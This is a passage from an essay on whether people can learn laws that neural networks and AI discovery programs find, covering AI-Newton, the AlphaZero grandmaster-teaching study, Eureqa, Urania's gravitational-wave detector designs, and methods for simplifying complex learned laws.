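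Other benchmarks also suggest that a formula can predict well without capturing the correct mechanism. *SysBio-SR* (2026) reports this for 198 models of biological systems, but it provides only one recorded trajectory per problem, which may be too little to distinguish one mechanism from another. *EurekaBench* (2026) reports that agents are very good at improving predictive accuracy, but often propose mechanisms that violate common sense and stop before resolving the uncertainty. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) scores prediction and mechanism separately and classifies a formula that predicts well for the wrong reason as a "predictive alternative".

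*From Observation to Insight* (2026) rejects a sharp division between laws and mechanisms and treats a law as a mechanism with exceptionally broad scope. Gravity gives this view some support. It is the mechanism behind Kepler's ellipses, but Newton could not say how one body pulls another across empty space, so his critics saw it as a law without a mechanism.

### How much can words convey?

A learner usually meets a new law through someone's description of it. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how much such descriptions convey, but with a language model as the reader. They generated data from mechanisms in published papers across 14 fields, and agents analysed the data and wrote explanations. Given an explanation without the data, the reader model had to judge whether a response would rise, fall or stay the same between two conditions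 that differed in one respect. This test is close to de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because the reader has to see qualitative consequences.

| Explanation given to the reader model | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism described qualitatively | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Explanation by the best agent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
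| Description of some other mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |

A correct qualitative description was enough for most of the comparisons, and the equations added only 9 to 15 percentage points. They probably helped most when two effects pulled in opposite directions and the reader had to know which was stronger. People may find equations less helpful than a language model does, so the experiment would be worth repeating with human readers.

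The agents' explanations were much worse than the true ones, partly because the agents overlooked evidence. Giving the agents summaries of how the response varied with the conditions raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Telling them instead to keep careful records of their own findings raised it by only about 2.

### Concepts that other laws can use

F = ma is short because people already have the concept of mass. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds concepts of this kind and uses them in later laws. The program works from experimental data rather than a trained network, but it illustrates the reusable concepts that a formula extracted from a network usually lacks.

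The program begins with positions, times and the geometry of each experiment. It defines velocity as the rate of change of position. To define the mass of a ball, it hangs the ball from a fixed spring and records how far the spring stretches:

mass of ball = stretched length − natural length

This works because the spring's stretch is proportional to the ball's weight. The definition also explains how to make the measurement, so anyone with a ball and a spring can do it. A latent variable inside a network is only a number, so a physicist still has to work out how to measure the corresponding quantity in a laboratory.

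Once AI-Newton has a law, it tries to extend it to other experiments. In collisions between hard balls, it finds that the total kinetic energy stays the same. When a spring is involved, that total changes, so the program searches for a simple term that would make it constant again and finds the energy stored in the spring. It later adds terms for gravity. It builds up Newton's second law in the same way, ending with a single rule in which a ball's mass times its acceleration balances all the forces on it. For a ball attached to a spring on a tilted plane, the explicit equation of motion is long and contains the plane's orientation in several places, but the program can derive it from the short rule, much as a student would.

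Fang and colleagues tested AI-Newton on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, and added random errors to the data. On average, it produced about 90 concepts and 50 general laws. They gave the program a good deal of guidance, though they say it had no prior physical knowledge. They sorted the objects into balls, springs and planes, included calculus among the allowed operations, and provided experiments simple enough to isolate one effect at a time. Physicists also had to recognise which concepts were mass and energy, because the program labels its concepts with numbers.

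In some runs, the program also defined mass by how quickly a ball oscillates on a spring. This measures resistance to acceleration, while the hanging spring measures the pull of gravity. The program found that the two definitions always gave equivalent values, so it kept only one. This shortens the list of concepts, but the agreement explains why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and Einstein made it a starting point of general relativity. Someone who learned mechanics from the final list would never find out that there were two kinds of mass to compare.

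AI-Newton could in principle run its experiments on a network that has learned to predict motion, since such a network also gives results for any starting conditions. The concepts AI-Newton found would then describe the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The best direct evidence that people can learn something new from a network's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't have, then tried to teach them to people.

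They found and filtered the concepts in four steps:

1. Select positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one considerably stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero chooses with lines that it considers and rejects. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same point in a chosen and a rejected line, look for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ throughout. Each such direction is a candidate concept.
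3. Test whether another player can learn it. The student is an early version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. Train it on some of these positions and test it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. Test whether it is new. Try to reconstruct v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and keep it only if AlphaZero's games always give the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

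Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. The novelty test is indirect because it compares how AlphaZero's network represents the positions that humans reach and those that AlphaZero reaches. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, but no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

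| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper's standard error for this average, 0.12, seems too small. Each gain is a whole number of puzzles, and any set of whole-number gains that fits the published results has a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. A standard error of 0.12 would make the gain very unlikely to be due to chance. With the larger standard error, the gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

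The study also lacked a control group. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, training on a concept's positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The players may have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked for stranger moves the second time. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level already look for such moves. They also note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and they call the study a proof of concept.

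### What the grandmasters learned

One grandmaster's score on a concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. In one of the first puzzles for this concept, he moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where Black would naturally drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This appears to waste a move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king less protected, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster correctly explained why provoking the pawn was clever.

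*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure with the concept of valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed some of the follow-up. In a later puzzle, he considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there. According to the preprint, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. They may have learned an idea without trusting it enough to override their usual rules.

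Even where the teaching worked, it is hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which could describe much of good chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. The grandmasters improved at finding certain moves, but nobody gave them a rule they could pass on to a student. Researchers who extract force laws, by contrast, have a precise rule but no evidence that it improves anyone's judgment.

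### New words for machine concepts

The description is vague partly because it had to use existing chess vocabulary. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They avoided the problem by teaching with examples.

Scientists sometimes coin a word for a pattern that a computer has found. Krenn and colleagues describe how researchers simulating sugar-containing molecules found recurring structural units and named them glycoblocks. Scientists can now use glycoblocks to reason about how a molecule's sequence affects its structure and properties, and to design new molecules without simulating each one in full. In the ammonia example, the researchers didn't need a new word because acid-base chemistry already had a suitable one.

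A new word is useful only if people can tell when it applies. AI-Newton's concept of mass meets this requirement because its definition specifies how to measure it. Someone who wanted to name a direction in a network's activations could test the name by having people study clear examples and near misses, then checking whether they agree about new cases.

The concept should also be stable. There is little point in teaching people a word for a feature that disappears when someone repeats the analysis, as most of those found by Patil's group did. A stable concept is worth teaching only if it also makes laws shorter or new problems easier to solve. Physicists kept the word "energy" because it helps with collisions, springs, pendulums and much else.

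### How to test teaching in physics

It is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable teaching test with a law extracted from a network. Cranmer's, Lemos's and Tan's groups measured how accurate their formulas' predictions were but did not report teaching the formulas to anyone. This test would be easier to design than the chess study because physicists can calculate the right answer to every question, and a much wider range of people could take part.

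The law should be one that nobody has learned at school. Suppose the experimenters simulate a world in which gravity weakens as 1/r instead of 1/r², train a network on the motion, and extract the formula. They could then randomly assign learners to four groups:

- One group receives only the formula.
- A second receives the formula with an explanation of its concepts and some worked examples.
- A third sees only examples of the network's predictions, as the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves.
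- A fourth spends the same time studying a different invented force.

The fourth group would show how much people improve just from practising this kind of problem. Half of each group should take one set of questions before the lesson and another set afterwards, and the other half should take them in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out.

Some questions should test whether learners can solve new problems without exact calculation. One could ask how much longer the year is on a planet four times as far from its star. The correct answer in this world is four times, and a learner who answers eight has used Kepler's third law instead. Harder questions could add a third body or ask which of two changes would have a larger effect.

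Other questions should test whether people can predict where the network will fail. Suppose it learned the force at distances from 1 to 10 and, like the piecewise linear networks of 2020, extrapolates in a straight line beyond that range. Its predicted force is 0.1 at a distance of 10 and falls by 0.01 for each additional unit of distance. At a distance of 25, the network predicts a repulsion of 0.05, but the true force is an attraction of 0.04. Someone who knows only the formula would calculate the true force correctly but would not foresee the network's error.

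These questions should include cases outside the training range where the network still works. For example, at a distance of 11, it predicts 0.090 and the true value is 0.091. Without such cases, a learner could get a perfect score by assuming that the network always fails outside its training range. Learners who can predict both where the network works and where it fails know when they can rely on it, which matters to anyone who will keep using it after extracting the law.

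The experimenters could also recruit enough participants from a large introductory physics course. Suppose the explanation raises the share of correct answers from 25% to 47%, the improvement in the chess study. The experimenters would need about 70 independent answers from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Several answers from one person are not fully independent, so the safest plan is about 70 people per group.

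## Can a network learn a law that is beyond human understanding?

A teaching experiment needs a formula that is short enough to give to students, but nothing in ordinary training requires a network to learn one. Computers have already produced results that their own makers can't fully explain. It is much harder to show that people could never explain them, and the answer depends on how a learned structure exceeds what a person can grasp. It can do so in four ways:

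- The formula is too long. The equations that Tan's group extracted from the disguised Lorenz system take up a few lines, but an extracted formula could fill a book.
- Too many variables interact at once. Even in a short formula, the effect of each variable may depend on the values of all the others.
- No short description exists. The network may have learned something closer to a table of cases than to a rule.
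- The concepts have no human counterpart. The formula may be short but written in quantities that mean nothing to anyone.

### How much a person can hold in mind

In 2001, the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of memory experiments and concluded that adults can keep about four items in working memory, the information a person holds in mind while thinking. An item can be large. The digits 149217891945 are twelve items to most people, but only three to someone who notices the years 1492, 1789 and 1945.

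In 2005, Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can consider together. They showed graphs to people with experience of statistics and asked them how the variables combined to affect an outcome. With three variables, for example, a fertiliser might help wheat more than barley in dry soil but not in wet soil. Accuracy and speed fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five the participants did no better than chance.

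Newton's law of gravitation is easier to understand than these problems. The force depends on two masses and a distance, but doubling one mass doubles the force whatever the other two values are, so a learner can think about one variable at a time. The force between two spheres in the Emory plasma depends on five numbers (a distance, two heights and two sizes) that can't be separated this way, since a difference in height can turn repulsion into attraction. Yu's group described the force by fixing most of the numbers and varying the rest. Each description is easy to follow, but probably nobody can picture how all five numbers work together.

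The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of variables. Among n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 variables have 45 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. At a minute each, a person would need about four years of full-time work to examine all the pairs among 1,000 variables, and about 1,400 years to examine the 166 million groups of three.

These numbers matter only if the pairs follow different rules. A thousand stars also have 499,500 pairs, but the same formula applies to every pair, and Newton's law adds no extra forces for groups of three. The proteins in a cell are a harder case because each pair may interact in its own way.

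### When there is no short description

Most possible tables of data have no short description. A computer can store any table as a string of n binary digits, and there are 2ⁿ such strings. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ strings are at least ten digits shorter, and each can describe only one table. So fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits.

The relations between quantities in nature aren't random, and physics would be impossible if they were. But much of the behaviour of some systems may come from historical accidents that no rule summarises. A network could predict such a system by storing those accidents. It might predict better than any law could, but it would not have learned a law, because a law is a compact rule.

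A failed search for a formula can't alone show that a network's law is beyond human understanding. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the length of the shortest description for every string, so there may always be a much shorter description that researchers have missed.

Even a short description of a network may not explain what it has learned. Vafa's transformer has 109 million parameters, but in principle they are all determined by the simulation program, the training program and their random seeds, which would fit in a small file. Someone reading that file couldn't tell what law of gravity the network uses, if any, without running the training and examining the result.

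### Two equations for a cell

The best-known equations that nobody could interpret came from a program that searched data directly, not from a neural network. Gürol Süel, a biologist then at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, had measured how quantities inside single bacteria rise and fall. He sent the data to Hod Lipson, whose group had turned the search program from its pendulum experiments into a tool called Eureqa. According to Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Eureqa almost immediately returned two equations that fitted the data and predicted new data. "We don't know what they mean," Lipson said. Süel first thought he understood the equations, then doubted it, and the researchers felt they couldn't publish them without an explanation.

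In Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, Lipson says the researchers had struggled with the equations for three years and that he might have found the answer. The article includes neither the equations nor the answer, so it's hard to judge how close he was.

Süel lacked a mechanism that would make the variables vary together as Eureqa's equation described. The equation's length was not the obstacle to understanding it. Science News' *Software Scientist* reports that Süel had worked out a possible equation himself and that Eureqa's was simpler. The variables probably weren't the problem either, because the program worked with quantities he had measured. Astronomers had similarly lacked a mechanism for Kepler's third law, which they knew for almost seventy years before Newton explained it.

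Another Eureqa experiment supports this interpretation. John Wikswo of Vanderbilt University and Jerry Jenkins of the HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology gave Lipson's group seven known equations for how yeast processes sugar, without telling the group what they described. The group generated data from the equations, added random errors, and had Eureqa recover them. When Lipson showed the results, Jenkins looked for a term that limits the transport of sugar into the cell, and found it. Jenkins could interpret seven equations because he already had a theory of what they described, while Süel had only two equations but no such theory. Süel's equations are therefore good evidence that a machine can find a law before anyone understands it, but not that the law was beyond human understanding.

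### Detectors found by a search

In the second case, people could inspect every part of the result and still not see why it worked. Gravitational waves are slight distortions of space that reach the Earth from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO observatory detects them by splitting a laser beam and sending it down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the two beams combine when they return.

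Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. The study appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025. The researchers began with a grid of cells, each usually containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the computer could change the layout by gradually adjusting numbers, much as training adjusts a network's weights. A three-by-three grid had up to 187 adjustable numbers.

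The search program, Urania, ran a thousand optimisations in parallel, returned most often to the best designs, and removed parts that had no effect. It used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The researchers scored each design at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, the program often found useless designs that were sensitive at exactly the frequencies tested.

For comparison, they optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors, for each type of signal. To beat it, a design therefore needed a better layout as well as better settings. The paper reports 50 successful designs, although its breakdown adds up to 59. For the signal that follows a collision between neutron stars, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could detect events 4.1 times as far away in every direction, and so might detect nearly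 70 times as many.

### How three designs became understandable

Krenn and colleagues examined several of the best designs and explained three in detail. They first made each mirror either fully transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if it made little difference. Where a group of mirrors only shifted the phase of the light, they replaced it with a single mirror. They could then look for familiar devices in what remained.

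In most of the designs examined, the lasers entered through the arms instead of the corner where the arms meet. The researchers worked out that this arrangement responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO's does, but can use weaker lasers. One design has two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

The supernova design contained a short cavity between two mirrors weighing only ten grams each. To find out what the cavity did, the researchers simulated the detector again with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't push. They found that light pressure on the mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold and the noise much less. They recognised this as a new version of an optical spring, in which light pushes on a mirror with a force that depends on the mirror's position.

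The third design, for neutron-star collisions, was the least intuitive. The simplified version that the researchers explained was only half as sensitive as the original, so it could detect events only half as far away and would detect about an eighth as many.

The researchers' close examination also showed that heat in the mirror coatings caused unacceptably high thermal noise in the simplified designs with short cavities, a problem the search had missed. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

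Many of the other techniques are still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. But the simulator that scored the designs used only known physics, so the difficulty is in understanding how the parts interact. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* points out that an unusual design may reveal a new way to use laws physicists already know.

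Unexplained designs will probably accumulate faster. Urania had to run a slow simulator for every candidate. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and found better designs within hours than direct optimisation found in five days.

### Arguments about a permanent limit

The cell equations and the detector designs don't show that anything is permanently beyond human understanding. Several philosophers and scientists have argued on more general grounds either that human understanding must have a permanent limit or that it can't have one.

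The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be cognitively closed to some part of nature, meaning that it can never form the concepts needed to understand that part. A monkey can't understand what an electron is, and McGinn saw no reason why humans wouldn't have similar limits. His main example was the connection between the brain and consciousness, which he considered an ordinary part of nature that humans can't conceive of.

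The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know every step relevant to whether its result can be trusted. He called it essentially opaque if human nature makes knowing all those steps impossible. For instance, nobody could follow every step of a modern weather forecast. Humphreys concluded that human abilities no longer set the limits of scientific knowledge.

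The mathematician Steven Strogatz is more pessimistic. In his essay *The End of Insight*, which Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes, he writes that "insight is becoming impossible, at least at the frontiers of mathematics", and he expects the same to happen in other sciences. By insight he means seeing why something is true, as well as knowing that it is. On Radiolab, he blamed the large numbers of genes and reactions that interact in living things. Süel disagreed and expected simple principles to describe even the most complicated processes.

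The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and so can a person with enough time and paper. Any advantage another intelligence has must therefore be in speed or memory, which people can extend with machines.

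### Long formulas and many variables

Length is the weakest of the four obstacles, because people can shorten a formula by naming its parts. James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electricity and magnetism in 1865 as twenty equations. Later physicists reduced these to four by inventing a notation for how fields spread and curl. This moved some of the difficulty from the formula to learning the notation, but students need to learn it only once.

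Humphreys is right that people can't follow some calculations, but that doesn't make the underlying law incomprehensible. Meteorologists understand the equations of a weather model without following the billions of steps needed to compute a forecast from them.

Training helps people less when a law has many interacting variables. In an experiment that began in the late 1970s, psychologists trained a student to remember strings of digits. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7. He was a runner and had learned to group the digits into running times, so that each item he remembered contained several digits. When the psychologists tested him on letters, he could remember only about six, because practice had not increased the number of items he could hold.

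A physicist who recognises an optical spring does something similar by treating several mirrors and a laser as one item. This works only if the system has parts that can be treated as units. If the effect of every protein in a cell depended on all the others, with a different rule for each combination, no proteins could be grouped this way. Strogatz's worry is most convincing for systems like this.

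Deutsch's argument doesn't remove the problem, because a person could work through a network's whole calculation and have no idea why the answer came out as it did. By hand, at one multiplication a second, choosing a single move with Tegmark's Atari network, which has 867,488 parameters, would take at least ten days. One prediction by Walrus, the fluid model with 1.3 billion parameters, would take at least 41 years. Deutsch claims that people can also create explanations, but the universality of computers doesn't establish this on its own.

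### No rule to find, or no concept for it

If no short description exists, greater intelligence won't help anyone find one. A mind with a much larger memory could hold the whole table, but it would still have no rule to explain. This limit is permanent and applies to every mind. Deutsch's view is compatible with it, because he claims only that people can understand whatever has an explanation. Süel's optimism is compatible with it only if cells happen to follow simple principles.

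The success of physics supports that optimism less than it seems to. In Quanta Magazine's podcast, Strogatz asks the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld whether physicists understand so much only because they ask questions whose answers are likely to be simple. If so, their record is little evidence about the systems they avoided, which are the ones where scientists most need neural networks.

Many physicists would accept useful results without an explanation. In *AI's black box problem*, a Physics World feature from July 2026, Malone quotes the theorist David Sutherland, who considers reproducibility more important than interpretability. Another theorist, Admir Greljo, suggests that people could check a fully autonomous scientific system by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. This fits Humphreys's view that science can go beyond what people can follow. But repeated tests show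 only that a result holds in the cases tested, whereas an explanation can also indicate where it will fail.

McGinn's argument applies to concepts with no human counterpart, and it is the hardest to assess. His comparison with monkeys has a weakness because monkeys can't use mathematics to reason about things they can't picture. Nobody can picture a curved four-dimensional spacetime, but physicists define it, calculate with it and often know what it implies without calculating. A quantity that nobody can name may still be understandable. Chen's group couldn't name the variables that its network found for a double pendulum, although physicists can already describe the pendulum completely with angles and angular velocities.

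Even an expert's first reaction is a poor guide to whether a result can be understood. Scientific American describes MELVIN, an earlier program of Krenn's that searched for experiments in quantum optics. One of its solutions made so little sense to Krenn that he assumed the program had a bug. He eventually realised that MELVIN had rediscovered a type of arrangement from the early 1990s and used it to solve a much harder problem. Once his group understood the idea, they could generalise it immediately.

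These examples show that strange concepts can become familiar, but they don't show that all of them will. Failure to understand a concept wouldn't prove McGinn right either, because someone could later find a better explanation. A long teaching experiment could provide some evidence. Schut's group has shown that a weak version of AlphaZero could learn the strong version's concepts from examples. If networks could reliably learn a physical concept this way, but able physicists couldn't use it after years of study and many different explanations, cognitive closure would become a more plausible reason for their failure. The grandmasters in the chess study saw only a few examples of each concept, so their failures are weak evidence of what people could learn with more time.

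## What can be done when a learned law is too complex for people?

People can use a law they only partly understand. They can work with a simpler version and keep track of its error, divide the law into easier parts, have an AI system explain it, or test it without understanding it. The best approach depends on whether the law is hard to understand because it is long, because its variables interact, because it has no short description, or because it uses unfamiliar concepts. Several proposals for making powerful AI systems safe rely on at least one of these approaches working.

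### A simpler law with a known error

Physics students learn that a pendulum of length L swings there and back in a time

T₀ = 2π √(L/g)

where g is 9.81 m/s². This holds only for small swings. The exact period is an infinite series:

T = T₀ (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

where θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians. For a swing of 20 degrees to each side, θ is 0.349. The first correction is then 0.0076 and the next only 0.00005, so the short formula is off by about 0.8%.

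| Largest angle | How much longer the true period is |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% |
| 20° | 0.8% |
| 40° | 3.1% |
| 90° | 18% |

It helps to know both the size of the error and how it grows. The first correction is proportional to θ², so doubling a small angle makes the error about four times as large. Errors also add up over time. An error of 0.8% is negligible for one swing, but after about 65 swings the prediction would be off by half a swing.

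Researchers can treat a network's law in the same way, by choosing a short formula, comparing it with the network over the whole range of conditions, and reporting the largest error and where it occurs. The average error isn't enough, because a formula that is off by 1% on average may be badly wrong under some conditions. This approach suits long formulas in which most terms are small, but it doesn't help when no short formula comes close.

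### Which parameters matter?

A long formula may contain dozens of fitted constants, most of which hardly matter. They are hard to spot because constants often matter only in combination. Suppose a sample contains two radioactive substances with decay rates a and b, and a detector measures only the total:

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

If both rates are 1, raising a to 1.1 and lowering b to 0.9 changes y, which starts at 2, by at most 0.0055. Raising both to 1.1 changes y by up to 0.070, about 13 times as much. The measurements therefore determine the sum of the rates much more precisely than the difference.

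Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, call models like this sloppy. To find the combinations that matter, they use the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for parameters a and b is

g = Σ (∂y/∂a)(∂y/∂b)

where the sum runs over all the measurements. When both rates are 1, the two derivatives are equal, so all four entries of the matrix are the same number S. Changing the rates together then has a sensitivity (an eigenvalue of the matrix) of 2S, while changing them in opposite directions has a sensitivity of zero, to a first approximation. In larger models, the sensitivity typically falls by a roughly constant factor from each combination to the next, over many orders of magnitude. Seventeen models from systems biology all show this pattern.

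Transtrum and colleagues describe a way to remove the unimportant combinations one at a time:

1. Find the combination of parameters that affects the predictions least.
2. Keep changing the parameters in that direction until the model reaches a limit, where some of them become zero or infinite.
3. Write down the simpler model that holds at the limit.
4. Fit the simpler model's parameters to the behaviour of the original, and repeat.

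For example, a reaction in a cell might have the rate k[A][B]/(K + [A]), where [A] and [B] are concentrations. With k = 1,000, K = 100 and both concentrations equal to 1, the rate is 9.90. Multiplying both k and K by ten changes it only to 9.99. So only the ratio k/K matters here, and the rate can be simplified to (k/K)[A][B], which has one constant instead of two.

This procedure reduced a model of how a growth signal travels through a cell from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 differential equations to six. The smaller model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. Its parameters also have a clear meaning in terms of the original ones. One of them is the product of four original constants divided by three others, so a drug that halved one of the four would affect it the same way as a drug that doubled one of the three.

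The small model is reliable only for questions like those used to build it. A reaction that hardly affects the measured proteins may strongly affect something nobody measured. The method also needs meaningful parameters to begin with, so it suits a long formula extracted from a network better than the network's weights. A network with a few weights set to zero or infinity is still unreadable.

Transtrum and colleagues suggest that sloppiness is why people can understand a complicated world. If they are right, Strogatz's worry about cells is partly mistaken, because a cell's overall behaviour may depend on only a few combinations of its thousands of interacting reactions. But their examples are models that people wrote, and it's less clear that the same pattern will hold for what a network learns from a system nobody has modelled.

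### Variables that make the equations linear

Another response is to look for variables in which the equations of motion are linear, so that each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. People can solve such equations completely, however many variables there are, because the motion splits into modes that each grow, decay or oscillate independently.

Take the equations

x′ = −x

y′ = x² − 3y

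The x² makes the second equation nonlinear. If we add the variable s = x², its rate of change is 2xx′ = −2s, and the equations become

x′ = −x

y′ = s − 3y

s′ = −2s

which are all linear. We were lucky, because the rate of change of s depended only on s. In most systems, each new variable requires another one, and the list never ends. The mathematician Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system can always become linear in this way, but it may need infinitely many variables.

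*Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings* (Moore, Mann and Chen, 2024) describes a way to find a small set of variables that predicts a system's behaviour almost as well as a larger set. An encoder network turns a short series of recent measurements into a few variables, linear equations carry these variables forward in time, and a decoder network converts them back into measurements. Training penalises errors over a long stretch of predictions and any mode that would grow without limit. The researchers try different numbers of variables and choose the smallest number beyond which adding more barely reduces the error. The journal *npj Complexity* published the work in December 2025, according to Duke University's *AI Learns to Build Simple Equations for Complex Systems* (2025).

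| System | Original variables | Variables in the Duke model | Variables in earlier linear models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | not given |
| Van der Pol oscillator (an electrical circuit) | 2 | 3 | 20 to 100 |
| Duffing oscillator (a mass that can settle in either of two hollows) | 2 | 6 | 21 to 1,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell | 4 | 3 | not given |
| Lorenz-96 model of the atmosphere, when periodic | 40 | 14 | not given |
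| Double pendulum, when chaotic | 4 | no clear number | not given |

Duke University says that many of the models are more than ten times smaller than those of earlier machine-learning methods. The table shows that the Duke models are much smaller than earlier linear models, but three of them have more variables than the original system. The pendulum model helps because its linear equations are easier to analyse, not because it has fewer equations.

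The new variables come from an encoder network and have no formula, so much of the complexity has moved from the equations into the variables' definitions, as it did when we described a spring by amplitude and phase. Moore and colleagues take the nerve-cell result as a sign that the original four variables are partly redundant. However, those four are the cell's voltage and three quantities that describe its ion channels, which biologists can study separately and block with drugs. The three new variables have no such meaning. The method therefore helps with interacting variables, but it can replace them with unfamiliar concepts.

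### Dividing a law into regimes

Newton looked for a single formula for fluid resistance and failed, and engineers often use two. The drag on a sphere is proportional to its speed when it moves slowly through a thick fluid, and roughly proportional to the square of its speed when it moves fast through a thin one. The Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, determines which law applies. The first law works well below a Reynolds number of about 1, and the second works well between about 1,000 and 200,000. From about 1 to 1,000, neither is accurate and engineers use a fitted curve.

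Dividing a law like this can help when many variables interact, because some may stop mattering within a regime. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of particles that move in random steps. Suppose one particle always moves one unit left or right. Another stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise moves two units either way. After one step, the first particle is never at its starting point and the second usually is. After 100 steps, each has about an 8% chance of being at its starting point, and the two are almost impossible to tell apart. Over long times, only the average and spread of the steps matter, which is why one diffusion equation describes many different liquids.

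The danger is that almost any data will look simple if we cut them into small enough pieces. We could cover the curve 1/r² with short straight lines and call each one a law. One way to detect such a patchwork is to require more accuracy. The error of a straight piece is proportional to the square of its width, so reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many pieces. The number of real regimes stays the same because the system determines their boundaries.

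Real boundaries should also stay in place when researchers retrain the network or draw a new sample. The five formulas that Vafa's group extracted from random samples fail this test because nothing physical separated the samples. The best evidence that a boundary is real is an independent reason for it. For example, the drag laws change when inertia becomes more important than viscosity, and this happens at the same Reynolds numbers for pollen in air and steel balls in honey.

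Some regimes follow the same formula but differ in behaviour. A pendulum swings back and forth if it has little energy and goes over the top if it has enough. In principle, researchers can recognise such regimes by their attractors, the states or cycles that a system settles into. *Characterizing nonlinear dynamics by contrastive cartography* (2025) warns that the differences can be subtle in real data, and that researchers often need a separate statistical test for each behaviour. Even deciding whether a series of measurements oscillates has taken a good deal of work.

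The Duke method found two regimes of this kind in the Duffing oscillator. One of the method's six modes hardly changes with time, and its value shows which of two hollows the mass will end up in. A spiral boundary separates the starting points that lead to each hollow, so a small change near it can alter the outcome. An exact mode would jump at this boundary, but the network's version can only change steeply, so the division is least reliable for starting points near the spiral.

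### An AI that explains and asks questions

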